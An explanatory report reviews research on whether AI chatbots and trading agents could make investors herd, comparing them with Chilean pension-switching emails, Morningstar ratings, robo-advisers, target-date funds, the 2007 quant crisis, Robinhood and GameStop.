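Funds rarely reveal how they use AI, so researchers have to infer it. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun, Yang and Zhang used the quarterly 13F filings in which US managers with at least $100 million in listed shares disclose their holdings. They measured how much more of a hedge fund's trading they could explain when they added ChatGPT's assessments of companies' conference calls to ordinary financial data about the companies. If the financial data explained 10% of the variation in a fund's trades and adding the assessments raised this to 12%, for example, the fund's reliance on AI would be 2 percentage points.

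By this method, 21% of hedge funds used generative AI in 2022, over 40% in 2023 and nearly 60% in 2024. The 2022 figure seems high because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November, but developers had had access to its underlying model since March. The method could also count funds that reached the same conclusions as ChatGPT without using it. This is less of a concern because the results held when the researchers controlled for older methods of text analysis, and a survey of fund managers showed a similar trend in adoption.

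Reliance is also relevant to herding because it measures how closely trades follow a signal that is the same for everyone. If the assessments explain 2% of the variation in each of two funds' trades, and both funds respond to them in the same way, the assessments add about 0.02 to the correlation between the funds' trades. That is close to the 0.025 correlation that Bucci and colleagues found between institutional managers before LLMs existed.

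So far the common signal seems to have been a good one. Trades in line with it earned an average of 2.57% per quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades against it. Moving from a fund at the 25th percentile of reliance on AI to one at the 75th was associated with an extra 2% to 4% a year in risk-adjusted returns. Prices became more efficient as hedge funds used more AI, although the gap between well-informed and poorly informed investors grew at first.

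The gains went mainly to large, older and more active hedge funds, and to those that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. Since results differed among funds with access to the same public model, they evidently did not all make the same trades. This is somewhat reassuring about herding among professionals, but private investors have no AI specialists to adapt the model's answers for them.

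AI may also lead funds to pay attention to the same things. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, found that mutual funds that adopt AI gather more information about companies' near-term results and less about their long-term prospects. Share prices then reflect the next earnings more accurately and the distant future less accurately. If many funds neglect the same long-term question, they could share a mistake about it for years, and arbitrageurs find such long-lasting mistakes the hardest to correct.

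### Few European funds advertise AI

AI seems much rarer in European funds' disclosures to investors. For *Artificial intelligence in EU investment funds* (2025), ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, searched 825,000 documents from 44,000 funds. Only 145 funds said they used AI or machine learning in their investment process. Those on the market in early 2024 managed just over €13 billion, about 0.1% of the assets in UCITS, the EU's standard type of fund for the public.

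AI was the main driver of decisions in about 30% of the 145 funds, and these held 5% of the group's assets. One fund mentioned generative AI, in a marketing document. As a group, the AI funds did not perform significantly better or worse than other funds, and investors had mostly been withdrawing money from them.

The search must have missed many funds whose analysts use a chatbot for research, because funds don't have to mention that in a prospectus. ESMA cites a survey in which 54% of asset managers used AI in their strategies or research, but only 14% considered it a key part of their process. The small total is therefore good evidence that few European funds let AI pick their investments, but weak evidence about how many managers ask it for ideas.

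ESMA also found that a set of AI-driven companies had grown from 9% to 14% of the portfolios of actively managed share funds since 2023. It notes that the increase was in line with the growth in the companies' market value. A 9% holding grows to 14% without any purchases if its share prices rise about 65% more than the rest of the portfolio. The increase could therefore have happened without herding, and it is not evidence that AI advised the funds to buy. However, the funds are now more exposed to the same bad news, so many might want to sell at once if AI companies disappoint.

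### Have professional portfolios converged?

Two papers by the same researchers report that professional investors' portfolios have become more alike. The reported increase in similarity is 12% in the paper that used real portfolios and 42% in the one that used simulated portfolios.

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) analysed the 13F filings of managers with at least $500 million. It measured cosine similarity, which is 0 if two portfolios have no shares in common and 1 if they hold everything in the same proportions. Average similarity rose from 0.089 between 2013 and late 2016 to 0.100 between then and the end of 2022. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, also by Meng and Chen (2026), used artificial portfolios designed to match the statistical properties of such filings. The average similarity of these portfolios rose from 0.21 to 0.30.

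| Paper | Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Systemic Risk* | Similarity up from 0.089 to 0.100 | Observed in filings |
| *Systemic Risk* | Overlap of ten largest holdings up from 37.7% to 51.9% | Observed in filings |
| *Systemic Risk* | Extreme losses 18% to 54% larger because of AI | Calculated from a calibrated model |
| *Systemic Risk* | Correlation between assets in crashes up from 0.72 to 0.88 | Generated by the model |
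| *Alpha Decay* | Similarity up from 0.21 to 0.30 | Simulated portfolios |
| *Alpha Decay* | Similarity up 58% among AI users and 19% among others | Simulated portfolios |
| *Alpha Decay* | Spread of monthly returns among AI funds down from 4.1% to 2.9% | Simulated returns |

The abstract of *Alpha Decay* calls the 42% increase simulated, but the caption of its main chart describes the similarities as "from SEC Form 13F filings", so a reader who looked only at the chart could easily mistake them for real data. The simulation can't test whether AI makes portfolios converge, because the researchers set how much AI the simulated managers use. It also starts from a similarity of 0.21, more than twice what the same researchers measured in real filings.

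Another headline result of *Alpha Decay* is that a profitable trading signal now loses half its value in 18 months, compared with about 58 months before AI. The model expresses this as:

half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ)

Here θ is how fast signals fade without AI, 0.012 per month, and δ is the extra decay due to AI. But the paper's calibration takes the 18 months as given and solves for δ, which is about 0.027. It therefore attributes all of the faster decay to AI, even if other causes, such as cheaper trading, contributed to it.

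Changes in share prices alone could have produced the observed 12% increase in similarity. Suppose two managers each hold ten stocks in equal value and have only one in common. Their similarity is 0.10. If the price of that stock doubles while the others stay the same, their similarity rises to 0.31 without either manager trading. A rise of about 7% in its price would increase their similarity by 12%. The largest companies, which most managers own, grew much faster than the rest of the US market between 2013 and 2022.

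Index funds, which resemble one another by design, also grew over those years. Meng and Chen report checks that control for passive investing and exclude the largest companies, but the simple comparison of 0.089 with 0.100 does neither.

Similarity also jumped to 0.131 in mid-2020, during the pandemic, compared with about 0.098 in calmer quarters. The paper interprets this as herding in a crisis. But the jump is three times as large as the long-term increase, and AI use can't have surged and then collapsed within a few months. Something else can evidently raise this measure by much more than the increase the paper attributes to AI.

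To test whether AI was the cause, Meng and Chen looked for managers who were open to technology before AI spread. As a proxy, they used the share of each manager's portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks between 2013 and 2015. But a manager with a large share in those stocks will look more like other managers whenever the stocks do well, with or without AI. They recognise this as the main threat to their method and call the causal evidence suggestive. *Alpha Decay* also describes further causal tests and their expected results, but gives no estimates for them.

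The estimate that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger depends on the same kind of feedback formula as the earlier trend-following example:

multiplier = 1 / (1 − r)

Here r is the further fall, in per cent, that AI users cause after each 1% fall. With r between 0.15 and 0.35, the multiplier is between 1.18 and 1.54. The researchers calculate r partly from the share of institutions that use AI, which they put at 70% based on the convergence in portfolios. That estimate assumes AI caused the convergence, which is what they are trying to establish in the rest of the paper.

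None of this is evidence about chatbots, because the real data end in 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. Any effect of AI on these portfolios therefore came from older machine-learning systems. Repeating the analysis on filings from 2023 to 2026, with share prices held fixed so that only trades count, would be far more informative.

### One-sided order flow

Even a correct measure of portfolios would reveal little about the third link, because a filing shows only what a manager owned on the last day of a quarter. Two funds that bought the same stock could have bought it on the same morning or two months apart. Quarterly filings would also miss most of a rush of selling like the one in August 2007, when funds with similar quantitative strategies sold at the same time.

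Order flow is more direct evidence of herding. Aghbabali, Chung and Huh claim that it became more one-sided after ChatGPT's release, as expected if people started to follow similar advice. But such a change could have other causes. ChatGPT appeared near the end of a long fall in share prices, and a boom in AI companies followed within months, so many investors would have wanted to buy the same shares even without a chatbot.

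Outages help separate ChatGPT's effect on trading from the boom's, because the boom continues while ChatGPT is down. In Xiaoxue He's study, retail orders did not become more balanced during outages. This is evidence against a large effect on retail investors in 2023 and 2024, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT made institutions' orders more one-sided.

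## Earlier cases of many investors following one adviser or rule

Investors followed common sources long before chatbots existed. Chilean savers switched pension funds after the same email, American savers chose funds by the same star ratings, and hedge funds traded on similar formulas. In most of these cases, one firm or one rule supplied the advice, so the first of the four links, similar advice, is certain. The evidence is about the other three links: whether people followed the advice, when they traded, and what happened to prices.

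### Chile's emails to pension savers

Chilean workers must put 10% of their pay, up to an income ceiling, into personal pension accounts. Since 2002 they have been able to choose among five types of fund, labelled A to E. Fund A holds the most shares, and fund E holds almost only Chilean bonds. In 2011 a firm called Felices y Forrados ("Happy and Loaded") began emailing savers to tell them when to switch funds, with little explanation, for about $20 a year.

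*Coordinated Noise Trading*, a 2016 working paper by Da, Larrain and colleagues, found that the switches moved $1 billion to $5 billion at a time, or 10% to 20% of the funds' assets. A $2.5 billion switch between funds A and E meant trading about $395 million of Chilean shares, while the whole Chilean share market traded about $205 million a day.

Share prices moved about 1.06% in the direction of the advice on the first day, after subtracting the movement of world markets. They stayed there for about eight trading days and were back where they started within 15, as would be expected if the advice contained no information.

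Felices y Forrados tended to recommend shares after a good week for the market, so the same market conditions could have caused both the advice and the price move. To check this, Da and colleagues used a statistical model of the firm's behaviour to pick 17 dates between 2003 and 2006 when the firm, had it existed, would probably have sent an email. Prices did not move unusually on those dates. After the researchers controlled for recent returns and other market conditions, the first-day effect shrank to 0.77% but remained significant.

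The size of the move is close to what the square-root rule predicts. The average switch of about $2 billion meant trading roughly one and a half times a normal day's volume. If the Chilean market's daily volatility was 1%, the rule predicts a move of about 1.2%. The match may be partly luck, since the flow was far above the range in which researchers have tested the rule.

### How a small minority moved the market

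By 2020 the firm had 130,000 paying subscribers and 690,000 Facebook followers, according to Aldunate, Da and colleagues (2023) in *Pension Fund Flows, Exchange Rates, and Covered Interest Rate Parity*. They found that 45% of all transfers between funds from March 2014 to February 2020 matched the firm's advice. About 384,000 people made those transfers, only about one in 25 of the pension system's members.

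Some of the matches must be coincidences, because the study counted any transfer between the recommended funds in the two weeks after requests began to take effect. But chance can't explain the behaviour of the most active savers. The firm recommended 74 transfers in that period, and among people who made 74 transfers, almost 80% of the transfers matched.

Young people, who also use AI the most, followed the advice most closely. When the firm recommended fund A, monthly inflows were about 4% of the fund's assets at most pension companies, but about 12% at Modelo, whose customers had an average age of 24.

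A lucky start helped the firm attract followers. Its first recommendation came just before a large fall in share prices, and its advertising measured performance from that date. Someone who had followed every email would have earned 26.5% by March 2014, compared with 21.0% in fund E and 15.8% in fund A. But hardly anyone had followed from the beginning, and a saver who joined at the fifth recommendation, when the firm was becoming well known, would have done worse than by staying in either fund.

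### Trading ahead of the followers

The price moved on the first day even though switches took four business days to take effect. Da and colleagues suggest that pension companies began trading early and that other investors bought ahead of them. The effect occurred mainly after recommendations to buy shares. This fits their explanation, because trading ahead of a sale often requires short-selling, which was difficult in Chile.

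In Chile, professionals who could guess what the crowd would do had a more attractive option than betting against it. They could buy first and sell to the crowd later, which makes the price move earlier but not necessarily smaller. This weakens the reassuring argument that professional investors could bet against chatbots' mistakes because chatbots' answers are easy to predict.

As a safeguard, the regulator allowed no more than 5% of a fund's assets to move in a day, and funds processed requests in the order they arrived. If savers asked to move 20%, the last of them had to wait up to four extra days, so anyone who expected a rush had a reason to join it early. In the published version of the study, *Destabilizing Financial Advice* (2018), Da and colleagues conclude that the restrictions made the flows larger.

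The switches also affected the peso. Fund A had about 75% of its money abroad and fund E only 6%, so moving between them required the pension companies to trade almost $850 million worth of pesos. Aldunate and colleagues estimate that this moved the exchange rate by 0.59% over a few days. In *Financial advisory firms, asset reallocation and price pressure in the FOREX market*, Pinto-Avalos, Bowe and Hyde also found pressure on the peso and higher volatility. Most of the savers probably had no opinion about the peso when they chose between shares and bonds.

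### The cost to other savers and the regulator's response

The emails also reduced returns for savers who ignored them. Pension companies prepared for the next rush by holding more cash, which earns less over a working life. For the same reason, fund A replaced some Chilean shares with exchange-traded funds, which are easier to sell.

Da and colleagues put the cost at 0.1% a month for a fund whose cash holding is ten percentage points away from the ideal. However, their calculation assumes that returns on the fund's risky investments have a standard deviation of 20% a month, which would be normal for a year, so 0.1% a year is more plausible.

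The pension regulator warned about frequent switching as early as 2013 but had little power over the firm. In January 2021 the head of the CMF, Chile's financial markets regulator, told a parliamentary committee that personal pension advisers were supervised but mass advisers were not. According to CMF's *Joaquín Cortez expuso en Comisión de Trabajo de la Cámara de Diputados* (2021), he also said that mass switching increased short-term volatility without changing long-term price trends.

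A law followed in April 2021. The new rules, which CMF (2021) announced in July, required anyone giving non-personalised pension advice to register, put up collateral, report to the authorities and accept supervision. Felices y Forrados closed that year because it couldn't meet the capital requirements. In 2023 a court fined it about $40,000 for false advertising, and the decision was under appeal later that year.

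Chile is removing the choice of fund that made the switches possible. From April 2027, workers' compulsory savings will go into a fund for their age group, according to the Subsecretaría de Previsión Social's *Nota Tecnica Reforma de Pensiones Ley N°21.735* (2025). In support of the change, the government cites a study of everyone who had switched funds, in which 77.5% did worse than they would have by staying put. Lehmann, Pérez and colleagues (2026) describe a proposal for ten such funds in *Transición a Fondos Generacionales* and expect it to end speculative switching. This remedy works for a compulsory pension system, but no regulator could apply it to people who buy shares with their own money.

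### One rating formula and whole groups of shares

American fund investors in the 1990s followed a common source much more slowly than the Chilean savers, who acted within days of an email, but the Americans' trades still moved prices.

Morningstar, a research company, gives investment funds one to five stars for past performance, adjusted slightly for risk and costs. Until June 2002 it ranked all US share funds against one another, giving the top 10% five stars and the bottom 10% one. But a fund's performance depends heavily on its style, such as whether it buys shares in large, fast-growing companies or small, cheap ones. After a few good years for fast-growing companies, most funds that specialised in them had high ratings, even if their managers had no particular skill.

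Investors who wanted a good fund put their money into the same kind of share. Five-star funds took in new money equal to 2% to 3% of their assets each month, while one-star funds lost 1.5% to 2% of theirs to withdrawals. The five-star funds used the new money to buy more of the shares they already held. This raised the shares' prices, which improved the funds' performance and helped keep their ratings high.

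After the dot-com crash, growth fund managers complained that their funds' ratings had collapsed for reasons outside their control. Morningstar responded by dividing funds into nine styles and ranking each fund only against others in its own style. From then on, every style had the same proportion of five-star funds.

Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020) studied this change in *Ratings-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations*. The reform was an unusually good test because the formula changed while investors still trusted the stars as much as before. An extra star brought in about 0.37% of a fund's assets per month before the reform and 0.48% after.

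| Measure | Before June 2002 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in monthly flows between the most and least popular styles | 3.3% of assets | 1.4% |
| Gap in monthly returns between the best and worst styles | 5.5% | 3.0% |
| Monthly profit from buying styles with rising ratings and betting against those with falling ratings | 0.9% to 1.0% | None |

Part of the fall in the return gap could reflect the end of the dot-com boom and crash, when some styles did far better than others. The months around the reform provide more convincing evidence. Money had been pouring into the top-rated styles and their shares had been rising, but both trends stopped as soon as the ratings changed, and prices reversed slightly. The crash had already lasted two years, so it can't easily explain a break in that month.

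Ben-David and colleagues also found that when inflows led funds to increase their holdings of a share by 1%, its price rose by about 0.6% in the same month. It then fell all the way back over the next one to two years.

That is a much slower reversal than in Chile. The outage study by He looked for herding among chatbot users but followed prices for five days at most, so it could not have detected an error that took a year to fade. The third link, acting at the same time, doesn't require investors to trade in the same hour or even the same week. They only have to keep buying faster than others are willing to sell at the old price.

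Morningstar's case also shows that a design decision few users notice can strongly affect where investors put their money. The company changed how it compared funds, and the same investor behaviour stopped pushing money into a few styles, even though nobody had told investors to stop chasing successful ones. A chatbot company could similarly have its model compare a share with those of similar companies instead of with the whole market.

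### Robo-advisers and their small footprint

A robo-adviser is an automated service that builds and manages portfolios by fixed rules. It seems to be the closest precedent for a chatbot that gives investment advice, and people worried about herding when robo-advisers became popular in the 2010s.

Robo-advisers are still small compared with the market. Wealthfront, one of the best-known American robo-advisers, had about $88 billion on its platform in mid-2025, around half of it in cash accounts. The rest equaled less than 0.1% of the value of the US stock market. With services that combine software and human advisers, such as Vanguard's, the industry's total is hundreds of billions of dollars, mostly in broad funds.

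Robo-advisers use similar methods and funds but recommend different portfolios. In 2016 FINRA, which oversees US brokers, published a comparison of seven services' portfolios for a 27-year-old saving for retirement. The recommended share of stocks ranged from 51% to 90%. The comparison is old, but it shows that services using a standard theory and a menu of index funds can still give different advice.

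D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, found that investors changed their portfolios when they used an automated advice tool offered by an Indian broker. Those with poorly diversified portfolios bought a wider range of stocks and ended up with less volatile portfolios. Those who were already well diversified cut the number of stocks they held. The tool tailored its advice to what customers already owned, so the same formula led them to make different changes.

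The tool also made users less likely to chase trends and less likely to sell winners while keeping losers. The two changes affect price swings in opposite ways, so it isn't clear whether the market became calmer.

In the United States the advice was more uniform. Rossi and Utkus (2020) found in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising* that a large service moved its clients from individual shares and actively managed funds into cheap index funds, and eliminated their preference for American investments. Baldinger found a similar move towards index funds among Mezzi's customers. In both cases customers joined at different times and sold different investments, so their trades were spread out.

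### What happened on stressed days

When markets fall sharply, one adviser can decide when all its customers trade. On 24 June 2016, after Britain voted to leave the European Union, the S&P 500 fell 3.6%. Betterment, another large robo-adviser, stopped trading for all its customers for about two and a half hours that morning to avoid the high cost of trading in a disorderly market. This kept their orders out of the opening rush, but many customers learned about the halt only later.

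On 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 fell 4.1%, and customers had trouble reaching the websites of Betterment, Wealthfront and several traditional brokers. The overload shows that many people wanted to look at their accounts, but it doesn't show whether they wanted to buy or sell.

Robo-advisers usually follow a rule that restores a fixed mix of assets by buying whatever has fallen. Neither episode is evidence that their software sold into a falling market. The greater risk is that frightened customers override the rule or withdraw their money.

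No study seems to have found that robo-advisers caused herding that moved market prices. This is only mildly reassuring about chatbots, because most of the research follows customers' portfolios without testing for effects on prices, and the services may be too small for such effects to show up. Robo-advisers are also limited to a short list of funds that their designers choose in advance, whereas a chatbot asked for an exciting investment can recommend any share, such as Nvidia.

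### Target-date funds, a herd that steadies the market

Target-date funds are large enough to affect prices, and their investors follow a rule even more closely, mostly by leaving their money in the fund. A saver or their employer picks the fund that matches the saver's expected retirement year. The fund keeps a set percentage in shares and gradually lowers it as retirement approaches.

Suppose a fund has $100, of which $60 is in shares and $40 in bonds. If shares rise 10% and bonds don't move, it has $66 in shares out of a total of $106. Its rule requires 60% in shares, or $63.60, so it sells $2.40 worth. In general, if w is the target percentage in shares and R is how much more shares have returned than bonds, then:

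shares sold ≈ w × (1 − w) × R × fund's assets

The fund uses the same formula to buy when shares fall. Its trades are largest when it is half in shares and much smaller when it holds almost all shares or almost all bonds. In the same example, a fund for young savers with 90% in shares would sell only $0.90, because it has few bonds to rebalance with.

Investors in ordinary funds tend to do the reverse. After a quarter in which the market rises 10%, the typical share fund receives extra money equal to about 2.5% of its assets, according to *Target Date Funds and Stock Market Dynamics*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. By the formula above, $100 in a target-date fund with 60% in shares roughly cancels the trend-following of $100 in an ordinary share fund. Ordinary funds hold far more money, so target-date funds cancel only part of the trend-following across the whole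 market.

Parker, Schoar and Sun, in *Retail Financial Innovation and Stock Market Dynamics*, looked for the effect in share prices. Target-date funds usually invest through other funds, which hold some companies' shares much more heavily than others. When the market did well, the heavily held shares had lower returns than they otherwise would have, as expected if target-date funds were selling them. Parker and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that further growth of target-date funds may make the market as a whole less volatile.

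A rule that works in ordinary months could still fail in a crash if savers panicked and left. The pandemic tested this, and Parker and Sun conclude in *Target date funds as asset market stabilizers* that the funds had a stabilising influence then too.

In this case, millions of people get the same advice, nearly all of them follow it, and they trade in the same direction after the same market movements. Three of the four links are strong, but the market becomes somewhat steadier because people following the rule sell after a rise and buy after a fall. It is therefore hard to judge the danger from the similarity of advice without also knowing whether the advice is to buy or sell when prices rise or fall.

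Chatbots may not reproduce this benefit, because GPT-5.2's savings advice rarely told people to rebalance in the audit by Choukhmane and colleagues.

### The hedge funds of August 2007

A contrarian rule offers no protection if its followers have to abandon it. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered enormous losses while the wider market looked fairly normal. The funds had arrived at similar positions without agreeing to trade together, because they had studied similar data with similar methods.

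The funds' holdings were secret, so Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo reconstructed the week with a simple stand-in. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, they simulated a strategy that each day bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The size of each position depended on how far the share had been from the average:

position in a share = −(its return yesterday − average return yesterday) / number of shares

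Because the purchases and short sales are equal in value, a general rise or fall in the market should hardly matter. Here are the strategy's returns that week:

| Date | Return without extra borrowing | Return with $8 of positions per $1 of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.3% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.4% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.7% |

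The S&P 500 rose on both the Tuesday and the Wednesday, so a falling market can't explain those losses. Khandani and Lo think at least one large fund began rapidly selling its holdings and buying back its short positions, perhaps because it needed cash to cover losses on mortgages or other credit. Its trades pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds owned and pushed up the prices of those they had bet against. Those funds lost money on both sides and began to cut their positions too, which pushed prices further in the same directions.

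Borrowing meant that a bad week could force a fund to sell. Suppose a fund had $100 of its investors' money, $400 of shares and $400 of short positions. A three-day loss of 6.85% on $400 would cost it about $27, leaving $73. If its lenders or its own risk limits allowed only $8 of positions for every dollar of capital, it would have to close more than a quarter of its positions, however good it thought they were. A fund with the same capital but only $100 of shares and $100 of short positions would have lost about $7 and could have kept its positions until Friday.

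Competition had encouraged the funds to borrow. The simulated strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, before trading costs. As more money went into the same opportunities, the funds became more alike and needed larger positions to earn what they used to, which made them more fragile.

The account is inferred from a simulated strategy and hedge funds' reported returns, so it can't establish who sold first or why. But the rebound on Friday supports it. If the shares the funds owned had really become worth less relative to the ones they had sold short, their prices would not have recovered so much in a day.

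This is worrying for chatbot users because the funds that herded for three days were arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a crowd's mistakes.

### Which features chatbot advice shares

None of the cases matches chatbot advice on every point:

| Source | When people trade | Size relative to the market | Response to prices | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felices y Forrados | Within days of an email | Very large: more than a day's trading in Chilean shares | Weakly trend-following | None |
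| Morningstar before 2002 | Over months | Large: funds owned about a quarter of US shares | Trend-following | Little |
| Robo-advisers | As customers join or portfolios drift | Small | Mostly contrarian | Little |
| Target-date funds | After market movements | Large | Contrarian | Little |
| Hedge funds in August 2007 | Within hours or days | Unknown, but enough to move many shares | Contrarian until forced to sell | Heavy |
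| Chatbots | Mostly spread out, but news can bunch questions | Small in large companies, possibly large in small ones | Depends on the question | Depends on the user |

Chatbots reach more people than Felices y Forrados did, but they lack most of what made its emails powerful. The firm sent all its followers the same message at once, usually offering a choice between two funds, and they moved their entire pension savings. Chatbot users ask at different times, choose among thousands of investments and mostly keep their savings elsewhere. The Chilean followers had an average balance of about $22,000, so 384,000 of them could move more than $8 billion in a market that traded $205 million of shares a day. The agent accounts on Robinhood held just over $250 million this autumn, in a market with thousands of times as much trading.

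Morningstar's old ratings are probably a better comparison for ordinary stock-picking advice. Investors checked the ratings at times of their own choosing, each thought they were picking a good fund, and the ratings favoured funds that had done well. When people ask chatbots for shares that will beat the market, the answers also favour famous companies, many of them recent winners. If these recommendations move prices, the effect is likely to build over months across a group of shares, such as semiconductor companies, and to fade just as slowly.

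Chatbots' advice about retirement savings, which mostly recommends broad funds, is closer to that of the robo-advisers.

Borrowing is the hardest feature to judge because the audits and surveys of chatbot users contain little information on how many trade with borrowed money. If shares fall 20%, a saver who owns them outright can keep them, but someone who borrowed half the purchase price has lost 40% of their own money and may have to sell. Borrowing matters most for shares that chatbots recommend often, because forced sales by some users would reduce the value of the shares that others had put up as security for their loans.

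Trading agents could combine several of these features. If many customers told their agents to sell after a 5% fall, nearly all of those agents would follow the same trend-following rule, and their orders would arrive within minutes. If the customers instead asked for a fixed mix of assets to be restored each month, the agents would work more like a target-date fund.

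## Social media, trading apps and copied trades

Investors can also herd without an adviser, because trading apps and online forums show them the same shares at the same time. Evidence from these apps and forums mostly concerns the last three links: whether people act on what they see, whether they act together, and whether their orders move prices away from value. Chatbots were not involved in the best-known episodes, but AI-written posts now appear on the same forums, so private advice and public copying have begun to mix.

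### Herding on Robinhood

Until August 2020, Robinhood published how many of its customers held each stock. *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses just over two years of these counts. On an average day, ten stocks accounted for 35% of net buying by Robinhood customers, compared with 24% for US retail investors in general. Selling was less concentrated in both groups, presumably because people can buy any stock they notice but can usually sell only what they own.

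The researchers looked for herding among stocks that already had at least 100 holders on Robinhood. For each day, they ranked the stocks that gained holders by percentage increase and counted the top 0.5% as herding episodes. This gave 4,884 episodes, or about nine a day. The average stock in an episode had about 2,500 holders and gained 1,100 that day.

These stocks then did badly compared with the market, and the biggest rushes came before the biggest losses:

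| Increase in holders in one day | Episodes | Average return over the next month, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | More than 20,000 | −1.8% |
| Top 0.5% of stocks | 4,884 | −4.7% |
| At least 750% | 45 | −19.6% |

Robinhood's customers didn't cause all of the price rises before these losses. The average stock rose 14% on the day of the episode, but 11 percentage points of that came when trading opened, so many customers were chasing a jump that had already happened. Stocks that jump often fall back anyway. After controlling for this, Barber and colleagues still found a loss of nearly 3% over the next five days. Prices also fell after episodes that followed an overnight drop, which an ordinary reversal can't explain.

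The losses appeared only in companies worth less than $1 billion. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a modest crowd could move a small company's share price but could barely move a very large company's.

### A list of twenty stocks

Robinhood's app had a "Top Movers" list of the 20 stocks whose prices changed most that day, with winners and losers mixed together. Most other websites list winners and losers separately. Robinhood's customers bought the biggest losers about as eagerly as the biggest winners, while other retail investors strongly preferred winners.

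The list's size cut-off provides better evidence that the list affected what people bought. Robinhood included only companies worth more than $300 million. A company worth $310 million should attract about as much interest as one worth $290 million if their share prices have moved by similar amounts. But Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood customers bought significantly more of the stocks just above the cut-off, with no such jump at a made-up cut-off of $250 million.

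A chatbot that names a few stocks could focus attention in a similar way. In the audit by Carlin and colleagues, Gemini recommended a median of 4.5 stocks, compared with the 20 on Robinhood's list. The chatbot presents its stocks as recommendations, whereas the list only reports price changes. However, chatbots mostly name large companies, and Barber and colleagues found no losses after herding into those stocks. The closest parallel is a chatbot that searches the web for small stocks whose prices are moving that day, because its users could all get the same stocks that rose that morning.

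Robinhood's outages also help in interpreting ChatGPT's. On 2 March 2020 the app was down for almost the entire trading day. Retail investors' share of trading fell by about 6% across all stocks, but by 28% in the 50 stocks most likely to attract a herd. Barber and colleagues cite a study by Eaton and others in which Robinhood outages reduced volatility and made shares easier to trade. Xiaoxue He found the same two effects during ChatGPT outages and attributed them to less herding, which the Robinhood result makes somewhat more plausible. But the evidence is mixed. Barber and colleagues also cite a study which found that the growth of retail trading during the pandemic generally made shares cheaper to trade.

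### GameStop

The best-known case of herding through social media is the January 2021 surge in the share price of GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops. The price rose about 2,700% between 8 and 28 January, from roughly $17 to a peak of $483, then fell more than 86% by the end of the first week of February. Many of the buyers had gathered on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum.

Hedge funds had bet heavily against the company, with short positions equal to about 100% of its shares. Many people therefore blamed a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy shares back, which pushes the price higher. The SEC (2021), the main US securities regulator, published its staff's findings that October.

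SEC staff found that purchases by short sellers covering their positions probably raised GameStop's price at times but were a small part of all buying, according to Harty's *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania* (2021). The price stayed high after the direct effects of those purchases should have faded, and the staff concluded that "it was the positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" that kept it up for weeks, as quoted in Fox Business' *SEC says GameStop meme stock frenzy fueled by ‘investor sentiment’*.

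The staff also found no evidence of a gamma squeeze, in which dealers who sell call options (rights to buy shares at a set price) protect themselves by buying the shares. Options trading by individuals had grown from $58.5 million to $2.4 billion in six days, but mostly in put options (rights to sell).

Retail investors arrived in large numbers, and the number of accounts trading GameStop rose from about 10,000 to almost 900,000 within a few weeks. Some hedge funds bought too. The staff couldn't tell whether people were buying because they believed in the company or because they wanted to hurt the short sellers.

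GameStop was an extreme case of noise-trader risk. A fund that sold the shares short at $20 and had to close its position at the peak would have lost $463 a share. Several brokers, including Robinhood, then restricted purchases. SEC staff linked many of these restrictions to clearing houses, which guarantee that trades go through, demanding more collateral. The restrictions therefore interrupted the buying for reasons that had little to do with the shares' value.

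### Copying another trader

On copy-trading platforms such as eToro and ZuluTrade, a user can have the platform automatically repeat another trader's orders. Copiers' orders are therefore similar and simultaneous by design. Copying is also concentrated on a few traders. *Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) found that the most popular 5% of copied traders accounted for 61% of all copying relationships on ZuluTrade and 93% on eToro.

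They also ran an experiment with 176 students in Heidelberg, who twice chose one of four assets. In each period, the riskiest asset had a 4% chance of crashing and was otherwise equally likely to rise 10% or fall 3%. Anyone who held it for all 40 periods had an 80% chance of a crash. Before the second choice, one group got no new information, another saw a list of earlier participants ranked by profit, and a third saw the list and could copy anyone on it with a click.

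| Before the second choice | Share choosing the riskiest asset |
|---|---|
| No new information | 32% |
| Ranked list | 48% |
| Ranked list and copy button | 65%, including those who copied someone who had chosen it |

Ranking people by profit favours those who took large risks and were lucky. In one experiment, 17 of the 48 participants who had a copy button used it, and 12 of those 17 copied the top earner. Participants whose earlier choice between lotteries was more cautious were more likely to copy, although this result weakened when the researchers accounted for other characteristics.

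The top earner then switched to a much safer asset and did well, so the 12 people copying this stranger, a quarter of the group, did well too. The experiment shows how copying affects risk-taking, but not whether copied orders would move a market, because a computer generated the prices.

Competitions between AI models could have a similar effect. If a tournament such as Alpha Arena ranks models by their profits over two weeks, the winner may simply have taken the most risk, but investors could still choose it as their adviser.

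### Choosing sources that agree

Investors also tend to follow people who share their view. *Echo Chambers* (Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins, 2021) studied 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for investors where users can label their posts bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). Bulls were five times as likely as bears to follow a user who was bullish on the same stock. Over 50 days, a bull saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did.

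Users did this largely on their own, because StockTwits has no strong system for recommending accounts or posts, according to CU Boulder, Cookson's university. The tendency was two to three times as strong among people who said they had traded the stock, and nearly twice as strong around earnings announcements, when public news might have brought opinions together.

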